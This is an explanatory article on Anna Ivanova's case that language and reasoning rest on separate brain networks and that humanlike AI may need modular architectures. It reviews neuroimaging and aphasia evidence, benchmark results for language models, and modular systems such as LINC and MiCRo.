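# Anna Ivanova's case for modular architectures in humanlike AI

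## What does Ivanova claim, and what evidence from the brain supports it?

Anna Ivanova, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that the human brain handles language in one system and reasoning in others. She infers that artificial intelligence (AI) may need a similar division to use language as people do. Such a system is modular, meaning that its different abilities rest on largely separate parts that exchange information.

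Ivanova is an assistant professor of psychology at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Georgia Tech's profile page, *Anna Ivanova*, lists a 2022 doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a postdoctoral year there. She developed the argument with the linguist Kyle Mahowald, who shares first authorship with her, and with Idan Blank, Nancy Kanwisher, Joshua Tenenbaum and Evelina Fedorenko, her former doctoral adviser. Their paper, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), is about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, initially to predict missing or upcoming words. They posted a preprint in January 2023. Ivanova recalled in the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning* that ChatGPT came out while they were finishing it. They updated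 the argument for newer models before a journal published the paper in March 2024.

### Two kinds of competence and two errors

Mahowald and colleagues divide the skill of using language into two parts. Formal linguistic competence means knowing the rules and statistical patterns of a language. Ivanova illustrates it with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" in her slides for a talk, *Dissociating Formal and Functional Linguistic Competence in Large Language Models* (2023). A speaker has to match "are" to "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

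Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of situations and social understanding. In Ivanova's example, six birds are sitting on a tree, three fly away and one comes back. The listener must work out that there are now four. "There are now five birds" would be just as grammatical, so the listener needs arithmetic to rule it out.

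The authors count the meanings of words, and the way those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal. They count general knowledge of objects and events as functional, because people can apply it to pictures as well as sentences. The two are hard to separate in practice because patterns in text carry a good deal of information about the world. Ivanova later conceded this in a paper she co-wrote, *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025), which calls the boundary "somewhat elusive".

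The distinction is meant to guard against two errors. The first is to take fluent language as proof of thought, which people do because they are used to hearing it from other people, who can think. Users made this mistake even with Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. The second error is to take poor thought as proof of poor language. Some critics list an LLM's failures of common sense and conclude that it can teach linguists nothing about human language. The two errors are logically equivalent, because if fluency guaranteed thought, a failure of thought would prove a lack of real fluency.

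Mahowald and colleagues judged models up to GPT-4 by this standard and found that their English grammar was close to human level but their functional competence was uneven. They asked critics to "give language models a break" over arithmetic, arguing that the language areas of the human brain cannot do arithmetic either.

### What the language network responds to

One source of evidence for that last statement is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. To test whether language and mathematics use the same brain areas, researchers scan people while they do a language task and a mathematics task, then check whether the same areas are active in both.

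Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, right beside areas that do other work. Averaging many brains blurs these neighbouring areas and can suggest an overlap that no single brain has. In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) describe a short scan, called a localizer, that addresses this problem. Each participant reads sentences, such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", and strings of pronounceable non-words, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The spots that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network. Researchers then measure activity in those spots while the person does something else.

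In most people, the language network lies in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active when people speak or type. It responds little or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles, music, faces, gestures or reasoning about other people's beliefs. In the data Fedorenko and colleagues assembled, it responded at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic input or task.

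The network seems to handle only part of language comprehension. It responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a connected passage, so it does not appear to process the connections between sentences. Casto and colleagues add that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. They infer that the network builds only a shallow representation of meaning, based on how people use words, and that deeper understanding requires sending information to other brain regions.

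Several brain networks outside the language network support other kinds of thinking. The multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres, is active in many demanding tasks, including logic and mathematics, even when the problem is presented in words. Patients with more damage to it score lower on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A separate network is involved in reasoning about other people's mental states, and another seems to connect the parts of a story over time.

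*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) compared the language network with the multiple demand network in the same 52 people. Participants read sentences and non-words under six conditions, from passive reading to answering questions about meaning. The language network responded strongly to sentences in every condition, while the multiple demand network responded to sentences and non-words alike when participants had a task to perform.

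### What people can do without it

A scan can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. To test that, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Global aphasia affects both speaking and understanding and leaves a person with a handful of words. Mahowald and colleagues report that people with aphasia this severe can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and navigate complicated social situations. In *Thinking Beyond Language*, an episode of the podcast Multiverses, Ivanova said that such patients laugh at a picture of a scuba diver biting a shark.

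The reverse also occurs. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can still speak while losing basic knowledge of the world, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. They fail even when tested with pictures. Since each ability can break down while the other survives, general damage or the difficulty of the tests cannot easily explain the results.

The aphasia cases have limits as evidence. Stroke damage doesn't follow the borders between brain networks, and hardly any patient had an earlier scan that would show exactly what the stroke destroyed. These patients also lost language as adults, after a lifetime of learning through it. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. The aphasia evidence therefore shows that a mature brain can think without a working language network, but not how much language helps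 build that ability. Mahowald and colleagues similarly conclude that a model trained on text alone could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

### Reading computer code

Computer code is a hard test for the separation because, like language, it has symbols and nested structure, and people write it partly for others to read. For *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned 24 adults reading Python, a text-based programming language that uses English words, and another 19 reading ScratchJr, in which young children build animations out of picture blocks.

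Participants read short programs and predicted what each would do. They also read plain-English problems that required the same operations, but nobody saw the same problem in both forms. One problem, which Ivanova discussed on Multiverses, asked for a person's body mass index. The calculation is the same in code and in prose, so any extra brain activity for the code version should reflect reading code rather than doing arithmetic. Localizer tasks identified each person's language network and multiple demand network, the latter by having participants memorise the positions of squares.

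The table gives the estimated differences in response. A positive figure means a stronger response to code.

| Comparison | Multiple demand, Python | Multiple demand, ScratchJr | Language, Python | Language, ScratchJr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code against sentence problems | +1.03 | +1.38 | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Code against reading non-words | +2.17 | +1.23 | +0.78 | +0.15 (not significant) |

The multiple demand network did most of the processing for both programming languages. The language network responded somewhat more to Python than to non-words, but the researchers detected no such difference for ScratchJr. English words in the Python code do not explain the discrepancy, because replacing the English variable names with Japanese ones in half of the Python problems made no difference to the language network's response, even in the 18 participants who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues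 think the network was most likely responding to something in the content of the Python problems, but they leave the question open.

The programs were short, participants read code but didn't write it, and most had only a few years' experience. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, a separate team (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) scanned 15 programmers with at least five years' experience each. They too found that reading code engaged frontal and parietal areas distinct from the language network, and that these areas overlapped with the ones for formal logic.

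### Judging pictured events

A less clear-cut result comes from *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether the language network handles meaning in general or only meaning expressed in words. Participants saw line drawings of two characters, such as a cop arresting a criminal, versions with the roles swapped, and simple sentences describing the same events. In the scanner, they judged whether each event was plausible or, as a control, whether the picture or sentence was drifting left or right across the screen. The analysis covered 21 people.

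If the language network served only language, it should not have responded when participants judged the drawings. But it responded more during the plausibility task than during the control task for both sentences and drawings, although the effect was larger for sentences.

The team then tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., who had lost much of their left-hemisphere language areas to stroke or infection. The men judged whether the same drawings showed plausible events. In a separate task, they decided whether a sentence such as "the cop is arresting a criminal" matched the drawing. Guessing would give 50% on either task. A different group of 12 healthy people of similar age did each task for comparison.

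| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Controls (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a pictured event is plausible | 91.0% | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Matching a sentence to a picture | 60.8% | 46.4% | 98.3% |

Both men could tell from a drawing who was doing what to whom and whether the event made sense, but neither could reliably get the same information from a simple sentence. The paper's title describes the language network as recruited but not required because healthy people use it for the task, but the task can be done without it.

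Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the language network may be active because people partly turn the picture into words and use word patterns as an extra clue. For example, "is arresting" follows "cop" more often than it follows "criminal". Later work makes deliberate naming a less likely explanation. In *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, people watched or listened with no task to perform, and activity in their language networks still followed the nonverbal material. But pictures of single objects did not engage the network in another study that Ivanova described on Multiverses. Something about events seems to engage it, but nobody has yet established what.

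These results rule out the simplest version of the separation, in which the language network responds only to language. The abilities may still be separate in what they need to work, but for pictured events the evidence comes from two patients. One of them, P.R., scored three standard deviations below the control average, which would be consistent with the language network normally giving some help. Both men had also kept much of their understanding of single words, matching at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. Still, they could work out who did what to whom from the drawings after losing the ability to do so from sentences, which is strong evidence despite the very small sample.

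### The challenge to the language network

Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate language network. In the letter *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reply to the review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev in the same journal. They call the localizer circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test the same areas for selectivity to language. They also argue that averaging over many kinds of linguistic material hides activity elsewhere in the brain, and that sentences on a screen barely resemble conversation, with its gestures and social setting. On their account, the so-called language areas are hubs that coordinate a shifting set of regions across the whole brain.

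Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply, parts of which Fedorenko (2025) summarised in posts on Bluesky. She agreed that many parts of the brain respond to language and noted that much of the review deals with them. She denied the letter's claim that the method averages over tens of thousands of measurement points, and said each region contains tens of points. Casto and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. They propose that language passes first through the core network, which may then send information to regions that also process pictures and other non-verbal input. They argue that those regions are no more part of the language system than of the visual system.

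The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because a localizer selects areas that respond more to sentences than to non-words, and such areas could still respond to arithmetic. One area that met this test, in the angular gyrus near the back of the brain, also responded strongly to meaningful material without words. But Fedorenko and colleagues no longer count that area as part of the network, partly for this reason, and excluding such areas does make the rest of the network look more selective. Better evidence comes from a method that uses no language task. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* (2025) traced a network from areas whose activity rises and falls together, and found that it closely matched the areas active in reading.

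The critics have a stronger point about where the language network ends. Fedorenko wrote in her posts that even the parts of the network tuned to particular meanings are "only driven by linguistic inputs", which is hard to reconcile with the response to drawings that she and Ivanova had reported in 2021. MIT's *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought* also describes 17 further language sites, five of them in the cerebellum, and three of those five respond during some non-linguistic tasks as well. But Drijvers and colleagues do not discuss aphasia in their letter, and the patients who reason without language remain the hardest evidence for a whole-brain account to explain.

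### From the brain to machines

The 2024 paper varies in how strongly it claims that humanlike AI needs a division like the one Ivanova describes in the brain. Its abstract posits that humanlike use of language "could require" specialised mechanisms, and the abstract of the journal version of *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* uses the same verb. The body calls it "a speculation" that models which master language use would "require or benefit from" separate mechanisms. It soon suggests that successful models "will need to be *modular*", whether engineers build the parts in or the parts form during training. The open questions at the end use the weaker phrase "may need".

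The brain evidence supports the weaker versions of the claim. It shows that one system that uses language well is divided in this way, but one example cannot show that every such system must be. When Ivanova and her co-authors ask whether a system without the brain's modular structure could have both kinds of competence, they answer, "In theory, yes". They recommend explicit separation as "perhaps the most fail-safe path" to humanlike language use, which is a judgement about engineering risk. Ivanova was similarly cautious on Multiverses, where she said the brain's modularity suggests that this "might be an efficient architecture".

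## Can scaling, fine-tuning or chain of thought produce reasoning?

Engineers would have less reason to build a modular system if existing methods could produce reasoning in a single network. One method is scaling, which means giving a model more text and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Another is fine-tuning, which trains a model further for particular tasks or behaviour after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A third is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In their 2024 paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged that all three had helped, but that none had made models' functional competence as robust as people's.

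### Scaling

As models grew, they became much better at grammar, but their functional abilities improved less consistently. Models may not even need much scale to learn grammar. Mahowald and colleagues cite one that trained on about as much language as a child might hear and scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

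On functional competence, the January 2023 preprint described a study by Collins, Wong and colleagues, who asked people and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, how to get a sofa onto the roof of a house. GPT-3's answers were all grammatical. Other people rated the answers out of 7, and GPT-3's scored 3.6 while a person's scored 4.8. When the question ruled out pulleys, ladders and cranes, GPT-3 suggested cutting the bottom off the sofa and breaking the windows, which scored 2.7. A person proposed building a large wooden ramp, which scored 5.0.

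The preprint gave several reasons to doubt that more text would fix this. Predicting words rewards a model for learning patterns in text, which may not carry over to unfamiliar problems. Ordinary text is also a skewed record of the world. Even where scaling worked, it took an amount of text that the authors called "ridiculously large".

Ivanova and her coauthors accept that text alone could in principle be enough for much of functional competence, so their case against scaling rests on what it had achieved in practice and the resources it required.

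### Arithmetic by pattern matching

The clearest failures were in arithmetic. According to the preprint, GPT-3 did well at adding and subtracting two-digit numbers but not at adding three-digit numbers or multiplying two-digit ones.

On Multiverses, Ivanova explained such errors by contrasting recall with working an answer out. People recall the multiplication table, but they work through long division step by step. A model has probably memorised the answers to many small sums, but it is unlikely to have seen a given sum with large numbers, so it would have to work out the answer. Its answers were often close but slightly off, which is not how people usually go wrong, so it seemed to be still matching patterns.

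She also mentioned that the errors may come from how models split text into chunks called tokens, which can turn a number such as 1618 into 161 and 8. If this caused many of the errors, engineers could fix them by changing how models split numbers, and the errors would be weak evidence that a model needs a separate part for mathematics.

In her 2023 slides, Ivanova argued that even when a model and a person give the same answer, the mechanism behind it matters because it affects how well a system generalises. For example, a model that has memorised sums of small numbers gets those right but fails on larger ones.

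### Impossible and unlikely events

Training on a skewed record of the world should cause a different kind of error. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn which events are plausible just by predicting words. They used five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), and left out fine-tuned ones.

Each test item was a pair of sentences, one describing a plausible event and the other a less plausible version. The model got the item right if it assigned the plausible sentence a higher probability. For comparison, people rated the sentences on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

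| Type of pair | Less plausible version | Pairs | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 96% | 100% |
| Likely or unlikely, person and thing | The actor won the battle | 395 | 89% | 99% |
| Likely or unlikely, from the earlier study of drawings | The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 85% | 100% |
| Likely or unlikely, two people or animals | The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 78% | 95% |

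Models almost always got the impossible events right but did worse on events that were merely unlikely. The two middle rows help to rule out simpler explanations for this gap. Models also lost accuracy on the actor's award and battle, where both versions have a person acting on a thing, so reliance on the rule that objects don't buy things doesn't seem to explain it. People made no errors on the cop and criminal set, so the unlikely events weren't simply harder to judge.

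In a wider comparison of seven models, even the smallest did well on impossible events. Accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with model size, but the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, still reached only 84%.

The models were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers replaced "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings hardly changed. The correlation between the two versions was 0.90 for people but 0.27 to 0.56 for the models.

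The comparison somewhat favours people. Averaging at least 18 ratings for each sentence in the main set removes many individual errors, and the researchers excluded participants who did not rate possible events clearly above impossible ones. They also scored the models on the probability of each sentence instead of asking them about plausibility. That probability depends partly on how common the words are, so a model might have learned more about events than its scores show. But none of this explains why the same models did so much better on impossible events.

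In her slides, Ivanova fits the result into her framework by classing the rule that a buyer must be animate as formal competence, and the finer judgement of which events are likely as functional competence. But in the abstract of a 2023 workshop talk, she called the distinction "much less clear-cut" for world knowledge than for grammar or arithmetic.

She attributes the gap to reporting bias, people's tendency to talk and write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. On Multiverses, she gave the example that she would not normally tell anyone she was sitting down and the lights were on. Text therefore makes unlikely events look more common than they are. She inferred that people must correct for this with some other model of the world, because the language they hear has the same bias.

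Reporting bias is a plausible explanation, but the accuracy scores don't test it directly. More text of the same kind would have the same bias, yet larger models did better on unlikely events. They evidently learned some of what people leave unsaid, so the bias makes this knowledge harder, but not impossible, to learn from text.

### A broader test of world knowledge

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 11 areas, including social relations, materials and space. In one of its 4,374 items, a piano is in front of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano is then on Ali's right, and if Ali turns right, it is on Ali's left. A model has to match each turn with the correct outcome, so it can't succeed just by preferring the more common sentence, and guessing would score 50%.

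The team tested 20 openly available models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best model scored 80%, compared with 95% for people, although the items were not meant to be difficult. Models did best on social interactions, averaging 86%, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 62%, where people scored 96%. People also made mistakes. For example, they often accepted that a bakery to the north of someone would be to the south once that person turned around.

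Larger models did only modestly better. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions had no consistent effect, at least when the team measured the probabilities the models assigned to sentences instead of asking them for an answer. The content of a model's training data may have mattered more than the amount. A small model called phi-1.5 beat every other model, and people, on physical dynamics, such as whether an object is rolling or sliding. Ivanova and colleagues suggest this may be because its training relied heavily on text written by other LLMs. But the test had only 75 items on physical dynamics, and changing the names and objects in the test shifted phi-1.5's overall score by up to seven percentage points.

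These results describe models available by early 2024, answering without a chain of thought. The researchers noted that one might raise the scores.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often improves functional abilities, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned from predicting words. Mahowald and colleagues point out that claims that LLMs succeed at theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, often concern fine-tuned models. The training text may also have included the test questions, so a high score could come from memory. Both possibilities are hard to check when developers keep their training data secret.

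Researchers can test for memorisation by slightly changing a familiar problem. Ivanova said on Multiverses that models' theory of mind scores fell sharply when researchers did this. These failures also need careful interpretation, because a model that wrongly predicts what someone believes is in a transparent box may have trouble with beliefs, or it may not have learned what "transparent" implies. EWoK tests single concepts partly to tell these explanations apart.

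Ivanova does not regard fine-tuning as cheating. She said that people also learn mathematics from examples, and that researchers need to know what a model has practised so they can work out how it solves a problem and where it might fail.

The preprint gave Minerva as an example of what specialised training can do. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM, a general LLM, on mathematical text with machine-readable notation, and also used chain-of-thought prompting. Minerva succeeded at mathematics problems, which supports the view that ordinary text and word prediction are not the best route to mathematical skill. It does not show that mathematics needs a separate part of the system, because fine-tuning changes the same network that handles language. It also leaves open whether specialised parts form inside that network.

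Ivanova tends to treat the two claims together. On Multiverses, she said that after the preprint appeared, developers had moved away from simply scaling models up and towards specialised fine-tuning and external tools such as code interpreters. She found both changes encouraging. External tools are clearly separate parts, but fine-tuning supports her case for modularity only if it makes different parts of the network do different work.

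### What changed after ChatGPT

The preprint avoided some of this difficulty by limiting its claims to "pure" LLMs, such as the original GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text. It described ChatGPT as more than an LLM because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback, and listed it among "modular approaches", which included systems trained for more than one goal. Under that definition, ChatGPT's successes could not count against the argument.

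By 2024, few people were using pure LLMs, and the authors judged them less harshly. The preprint described LLMs' functional competence as "in its infancy" and had a section on their "failure" to acquire it. The corresponding section of the 2024 version says that "non-augmented" LLMs "fall short" and calls their functional competence uneven. It also adds guidance on judging fine-tuned models and those with secret training data.

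The preprint took a stronger position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. It argued that a humanlike AGI "cannot be reached simply by getting really good at predicting upcoming words", and ended with advice for people who saw language models as a route to AGI. The 2024 version gives much the same advice to anyone hoping to improve machine learning systems. In both versions, the authors recommend modular systems "instead of, or in addition to," further scaling, so they don't ask developers to stop making models larger.

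Some of the preprint's criticisms quickly became outdated. For example, it said that models could not follow a full conversation because they typically took in only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, but developers soon raised that limit.

### From chain of thought to reasoning models

Mahowald and colleagues found in 2024 that chain of thought had closed part of the gap in arithmetic and logic but was not reliable. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which are LLMs that learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before answering. During training, the model tries many approaches, and rewards for correct answers make the successful ones more likely.

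The arithmetic failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now history. Systems built on LLMs can prove theorems that mathematicians had left open.

Fedorenko, one of Ivanova's co-authors, said in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that "up until recently" she had been among those who thought neural networks that could reason were still a long way off. Her expectations changed after reasoning models appeared and did much better at mathematics and writing code.

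The article reports on a 2025 study, published in the journal *PNAS*, that Andrea Gregor de Varda led in Fedorenko's laboratory. The researchers gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within each type of problem and between types. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

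The result does not show that models and people solve the problems in the same way. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that de Varda's team had inferred a shared cause from a correlation. Harder problems may simply need more steps, whatever method the solver uses. De Varda's team replied that the chains of thought are linked to accuracy and reflect what makes a problem complex.

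In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tested whether models' effort still matches people's on problems that call for the best explanation of some facts. The logical form of these problems doesn't reveal how difficult they are, which should make it harder for a model to match human effort through a shortcut. The match remained, and models and people tended to make similar errors. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that giving two models from the same family a larger or smaller budget for reasoning did not change how closely their effort matched people's, but cautions that the number of tokens is only a rough measure of effort.

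De Varda thinks that these models, like people, probably do not reason in language, even though they write out long chains of thought. The written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so he suspects that the real computation takes place in an abstract form inside the network. The errors show that the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. They are weaker evidence that the computation is non-linguistic, because a network that relies on patterns in language could also produce faulty text.

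Reasoning models support Ivanova's claim that word prediction alone was not enough, because their developers added a different training goal, as the preprint had recommended. But they count against any suggestion that a network trained on text can't learn to follow a long procedure. Vankov and colleagues note that de Varda's team also saw its own findings as a challenge to the view that humanlike thinking requires a symbolic design, one built to apply explicit rules to symbols. Ivanova had been tentative on that point, saying on Multiverses that mathematics and logic "might" need a more symbolic method than pattern matching, and that LLMs could perhaps learn one.

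Ivanova kept the same framework after the first reasoning models appeared. In the abstract of her May 2025 talk, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Humans and in Machines*, she again distinguishes formal from functional competence and warns against mistaking fluent language for thought. She also proposes using methods from the study of human intelligence to separate the abilities of AI systems. Better test scores alone can't show whether a model uses separate parts for language and reasoning, because a network without such a division could give the same answers as one with it.

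## What would a modular system look like, and why copy the brain?

Mahowald and colleagues describe two ways to separate language from reasoning in a machine. Designers can build a system from separate parts, each with its own job (architectural modularity), or train a single network under conditions that encourage specialised parts to form inside it (emergent modularity).

Architectural modularity has the longer history. For example, some systems answer questions about pictures using separate parts for vision, language and reasoning. Tool augmentation, a recent version of this approach, lets an LLM call an outside program, such as a calculator, database or planner.

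The case for emergent modularity began with networks outside language, some of which had developed specialised parts that nobody designed. Engineers can encourage this specialisation by building a mixture-of-experts model. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) explains that such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network that sends each input to only a few of them. This lets engineers enlarge the model without a proportional increase in computation. The gating network learns during training which experts to use for each input, so an expert need not correspond to a skill a psychologist would recognise, such as grammar or arithmetic.

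### An interface to thought

In her 2023 slides, Ivanova follows the story of the six birds with the expression "6 - 3 + 1" and then the answer, 4. On Multiverses, she described how a machine could divide up a mathematics problem of this kind. Applied to the birds, her method has three steps:

1. The LLM reads that six birds were in a tree, three left and one returned, and translates the story into 6 − 3 + 1.
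2. A code interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in code, computes 4.
3. The LLM puts the result into words: "There are now four birds."

If the expression is right, the interpreter would be just as accurate with six million birds, because it applies the rules of arithmetic and doesn't need earlier examples of similar sums.

Ivanova said that in a modular system language is "an interface to thought", "not a replacement for thought". She described the brain the same way, with the language network extracting meaning from "fuzzy, imprecise words" and passing it to systems that can solve the problem. She thinks that when people read a calculation described in prose, the information goes through the language network to the multiple demand network, which does the arithmetic.

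### Plug-ins and translators

In 2023, OpenAI announced plug-ins that would let its GPT models call outside services. Ivanova told the McGovern Institute that this was "very similar to what we suggest", since the language model becomes an interface to a specialised module. A mathematics plug-in fitted that description better than a flight-booking one, because mathematics is a recognisable kind of thinking and flight booking has no counterpart in the brain. Commercial LLMs now routinely run code and search the web.

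Some researchers have designed systems around the translation step. Unlike arithmetic, everyday reasoning often involves uncertainty. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) use an LLM to translate sentences into a probabilistic program, which is code that describes the possible outcomes of a situation and how likely each one is. One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. General knowledge, such as that stronger teams tend to win, becomes a definition in the program. A report that one team beat another becomes a condition, and a question about the next match becomes a query. A separate inference engine then considers the possible states of the world that fit the conditions and calculates how probable each answer is.

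The same method handles family trees, objects on a table and people's plans, with a physics simulator or a planner added when needed. Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote this paper, also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Ivanova, which calls the approach promising. But Wong and colleagues describe their examples as minimal and did not set out to measure how often an LLM translates an unfamiliar problem correctly.

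*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar design on logic problems. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, and the system must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. An LLM translates the sentences into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their properties. A theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic, then works out what follows. The system translates each problem ten times and takes the most common answer.

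On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, 26 percentage points more than with chain of thought. Results were more mixed on FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts. The prover raised the score of StarCoder+, a fairly small open model, from 41.8% to 56.0%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with chain of thought, but the difference was not statistically significant.

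Olausson and colleagues also had the LLMs write the logical formulas and then judge the conclusion without the prover. Writing the formulas did not seem to help on its own, so the gains came from having the prover do the deduction.

The remaining errors were often translation errors. In one problem, anyone who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. The LLM's formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover could not derive that he had gained knowledge. Some formulas also broke the rules of the notation, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-4 to 38% for StarCoder+.

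Ben Lipkin, a joint first author of *LINC*, made this approach the subject of his doctoral thesis, *Modular Cognitive Architecture in Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. According to the abstract published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences for his December 2025 defence, vague language is hard to translate into strict logic because a word such as "tall" has no exact cut-off. To handle this, Lipkin leaves "holes" in the program and fills them with a range of possible completions, each with its own probability. He found that LLMs could match people's graded interpretations well.

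### Specialists inside one network

The systems above leave the LLM whole and attach something to it. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided up the LLM itself in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Each layer of their model, MiCRo, contains four experts based on brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one of the four.

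An article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works, illustrates this with a dinner bill. Emma wants to split 60 francs among three friends, but she knows that Jake has lost his job and is too proud to mention it. The router sends the numbers to the logic expert and the words about Jake's situation to the social expert.

The team started with existing pretrained models, including two from Meta's Llama family, and trained them in three stages. The first two stages used only 3,055 worked examples, split about evenly among logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Another LLM, GPT-4o, had labelled each phrase in the worked answers with the expert that should handle it. The third stage used a much larger set of general instructions without these labels, and the experts kept their specialities. MiCRo combines the two kinds of modularity because the designers built the compartments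 but training determined what each one does.

The researchers disabled the experts one at a time to check that they did different work. Mathematics scores fell without the logic expert, and most scores fell sharply without the language expert. Disabling the social expert slightly improved mathematics scores, which suggests that irrelevant experts can lower performance. The router also tended to use the language expert in the early layers and the other experts later, much as the brain processes the words of a problem before reasoning about it.

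The researchers compared MiCRo with two models they trained on the same amount of data. One was an ordinary undivided model, and the other had four experts but no training to specialise them. The table gives the scores for the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, from the October 2025 version of the paper.

| Test | Undivided | Four experts, unspecialised | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.0% | 51.6% | 57.2% |
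| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 14.4% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 48.6% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 44.1% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

Dividing the model lowered its scores, and specialising the experts recovered most of the loss on school mathematics but little on the last two tests. The 1-billion-parameter version did better, scoring 31.2% on MMLU against the undivided model's 29.7% and trailing it only slightly on the other three. AlKhamissi and colleagues fairly describe MiCRo as competitive with comparable models, but engineers who want only accuracy have little reason to divide a model based on these scores.

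The design also depends on details unrelated to the brain. In MiCRo, each expert has its own attention mechanism, the component that relates each token to earlier ones. The researchers also tried a standard mixture-of-experts design, in which the experts share that mechanism, but the same training failed to produce the intended specialists in their 1.7-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. Nobody has yet shown that MiCRo works at larger sizes.

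### Reasons for copying the brain

Ivanova starts from the premise that "differences in a mechanism's internal structure affect behavior", as she told the McGovern Institute. In her slides, she lists generalisation, consistency, factual accuracy and combining words with images as abilities that depend on the mechanism.

The evidence is strongest for generalisation. Olausson and colleagues showed the LLMs eight example problems from FOLIO, whose problems average about five premises, then tested them on ProofWriter, whose problems average about nineteen. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on problems that needed more than one step of deduction, but with the prover it was nearly perfect even on problems that needed five. Reasoning models can now follow much longer arguments without a prover, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

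The prover made the deduction consistent, but not the translation into formulas. A prover always draws the same conclusion from the same formulas, whereas GPT-4 sometimes wrote that there was no evidence for a claim and then declared the claim false. But the LLM did not translate a problem the same way every time, so the system needed a vote among ten translations.

Mahowald and colleagues argue that a separate store of knowledge would help with factual accuracy because it would be easier to correct. When a country elects a new president, a person can learn this from one sentence. To correct an LLM, engineers have to find the old fact among its parameters and change it, along with whatever follows from it, while leaving other facts alone. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge, however, that existing knowledge bases cover too little.

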